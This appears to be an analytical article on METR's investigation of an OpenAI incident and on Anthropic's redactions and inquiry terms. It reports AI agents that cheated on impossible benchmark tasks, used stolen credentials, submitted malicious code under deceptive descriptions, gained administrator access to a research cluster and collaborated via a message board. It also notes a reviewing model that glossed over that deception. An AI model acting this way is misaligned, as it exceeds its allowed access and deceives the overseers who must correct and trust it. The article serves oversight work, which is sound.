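Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had published the day before, about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question is fair, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in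 an answer that puts some of the blame on a faulty benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that the benchmark's impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problem. So the investigators could explain what the agents had done, but not how likely it was to happen again.

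OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence the investigators saw came from its last week. The episode was much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity leading up to the attack began in May. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in the technology newsletter Platformer, agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" between 13 and 19 July. The period covered by the outside investigation therefore ended just as the agents were gaining more access to OpenAI's own systems.

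The cut-off also weakened the evidence from before 13 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained access that might have let them edit or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the later days to check.

The investigators could not run the main model either, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that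 this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

### The criticism and the authors' answer

Critics said the scope was much too narrow. Some also argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had set the dates, could remove text and could decline to invite METR next time.

The investigators did a good job of checking whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. They then tested the collection by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection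 were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

METR could run a similar test on the Claude transcripts by sampling internet connections from Irregular's or Anthropic's network logs and checking whether a transcript in its collection accounts for each one. If some connections had no matching transcript, METR would know that runs were missing, even if Anthropic had assembled the collection.

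The authors concede much of the criticism about their dependence on companies' goodwill. In a footnote, they wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

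This disclosure is frank, but readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. That is a reason to trust the report's facts more than its emphasis. OpenAI's own report needs separate scrutiny, because Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims.

### How Anthropic's terms compare

| | OpenAI investigation | Claude investigation |
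|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | METR's published questions, including causes in training |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents too |
| Running the main models | Not possible | Proposed by Anthropic in July, not confirmed since |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Interviews allowed, number not stated |
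| Company's control over the text | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Not stated |

On time and scope, Anthropic's terms are clearly better, since METR's questions this time include the ones that OpenAI excluded.

The Claude incidents should also be easier to investigate. Wijk and colleagues said they would have been more confident in their findings if the incident had been simple enough for people to examine by hand. Seven runs are few enough for people to read closely. METR would still need AI to search the millions of other transcripts, and its experience with Sol suggests that it should not rely on Claude alone. A model from another developer would be less likely to share Claude's blind spots. But Anthropic would have to let METR show confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, or METR would have to run an open model on Anthropic's machines.

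The important unknown is how much Anthropic can remove from the report. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. OpenAI also cut some context about how the main model was trained. Anthropic removed far more from METR's November assessment.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR concluded in that assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

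Readers can see some of the evidence METR saw. On Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk.

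Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a safety argument for this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. But keeping useful information from competitors also helps Anthropic commercially, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. An outsider cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

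METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in weighing the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it, because other experts who might weigh it differently do not have access to it.

The access was still worth having. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied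 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would probably not have learned that Anthropic was less sure in private.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in the review that accompanied the assessment. It accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was able to publish this disagreement despite heavy redactions.

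### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the complete assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the full report or the missing information. White gave the same general reason for all the redactions, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

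Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing information, but does not prevent a company from showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. This argument is hard to dismiss because Anthropic had already shown the material to METR in confidence. A committee of politicians has less technical expertise than METR and may be more likely to leak the material, but White did not make that argument in the letter.

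The request does not concern the Claude incidents. But if METR published a redacted report on those incidents and somebody asked for the redacted parts, Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding anything about training.

### Money, staff and capacity

METR is funded by donations and does not take payment for its assessments. It does accept free access and tokens from the companies it works with. Chan and Huamani report that it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so some of this support goes to work other than examining the companies.

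The amounts seem too small to buy influence. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 in credits at OpenAI, around 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. Donations can also create conflicts of interest if the donors have large stakes in AI companies, so METR's policy on company money does not rule out every funding conflict.

METR would find it much harder to replace its access than its funding, because no donor can give it transcripts of an unreleased model. At OpenAI, the team needed a version of Sol without its cyber classifiers, because the usual one kept blocking their analysis. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. OpenAI agreed to both requests, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation without formally refusing anything.

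Under Anthropic's criteria, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding policy fits the financial criterion well. METR can less easily claim operational independence because its team works in Anthropic's offices and on Anthropic's equipment, although it would see less from outside.

People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Such experience helps an investigator know where a company might keep its records and which questions its staff would rather avoid. But an investigator who has friends at Anthropic, or hopes to work there, may hesitate to embarrass it, even if banned from holding equity.

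Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, has raised the same concern about a public body. She asked the UK government how it had assessed conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a state research funding agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step back from some decisions. METR could usefully answer both questions about its own investigators. It named the people who wrote its OpenAI report, and if it does the same for the Claude incidents, readers will at least be able to check the investigators' backgrounds.

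METR's record is some evidence that it has not become too close to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other things, it objected that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so public criticism did not end the relationship. Still, a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than the publication of damaging facts that were previously unknown.

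METR has also accepted restrictive terms and told readers about them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR disclosed this at the start and wrote that no other report on its website had required such approval. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of its misalignment section, so the terms have not steadily improved since then.

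Limited capacity may be the most ordinary of these problems and the hardest to fix quickly. The OpenAI team had three people and six days to make sense of more than a thousand very long transcripts. This autumn METR had staff on the speed-up assessment, the embedded team and the Claude incidents, all at the same company. Money helps, but few people have the technical skill to do this work, and AI companies want to hire them too.

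Anthropic's response is to use more evaluators. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. None of them is known to be examining the four incidents.

### Whether an inquiry needs legal powers

Anthropic was not required to give METR access, and it sometimes refuses access to outside evaluators. It initially withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, for example. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that this raised fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. AISI had results for Mythos 5.1 by late October, so it did eventually get access.

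The main argument for a voluntary inquiry is what such inquiries have already produced. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the attack, and published a detailed report four weeks later. Few legal inquiries move that fast. OpenAI's staff answered questions during a busy period and supplied more data than they had first offered. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was collecting transcripts for METR. A company that expected prosecutors might have asked its lawyers to approve every document, and its staff would probably have said less.

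It is also somewhat unclear what an inspector with legal powers would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI report, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public because nobody can develop good standards by relying on judgements they cannot examine.

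This is a reason not to expect too much from a new regulator, but also a criticism of the present arrangement. The November assessment is close to what Cotra warned about, because readers got METR's judgement without most of the evidence behind it. A law could at least limit what a company may withhold, and let someone else decide whether a passage is a trade secret.

Legal powers would also deal with the problem in the footnote to the OpenAI report. If a company could not refuse an investigation, investigators would not have to worry that a harsh report would keep them out next time. They could choose their own dates and questions, and require evidence from other firms such as Irregular. They could also order a company to preserve a model and let them test it under supervision. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's main model, which the company had locked away.

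An investigator can have the power to compel evidence without making everyone defensive. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can demand evidence, but the law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less to fear from its conclusions. Lawmakers could give an AI investigator the same power and protect its reports in the same way, though people harmed in an incident would then have to prove their case from other evidence.

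Formal powers are not always effective. Commons committees can call for documents, but they can do little to force a company based abroad to produce them, and Byrne's letters to Anthropic were requests. An AI law would need penalties large enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size, and a body with enough skilled staff to enforce it.

UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions that Byrne's committee might ask the four companies, including whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Reporting is the more basic of the two here, because METR cannot ask to investigate an incident it doesn't know about. But a duty to report would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it. The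 law would also have to require companies to search their own records.
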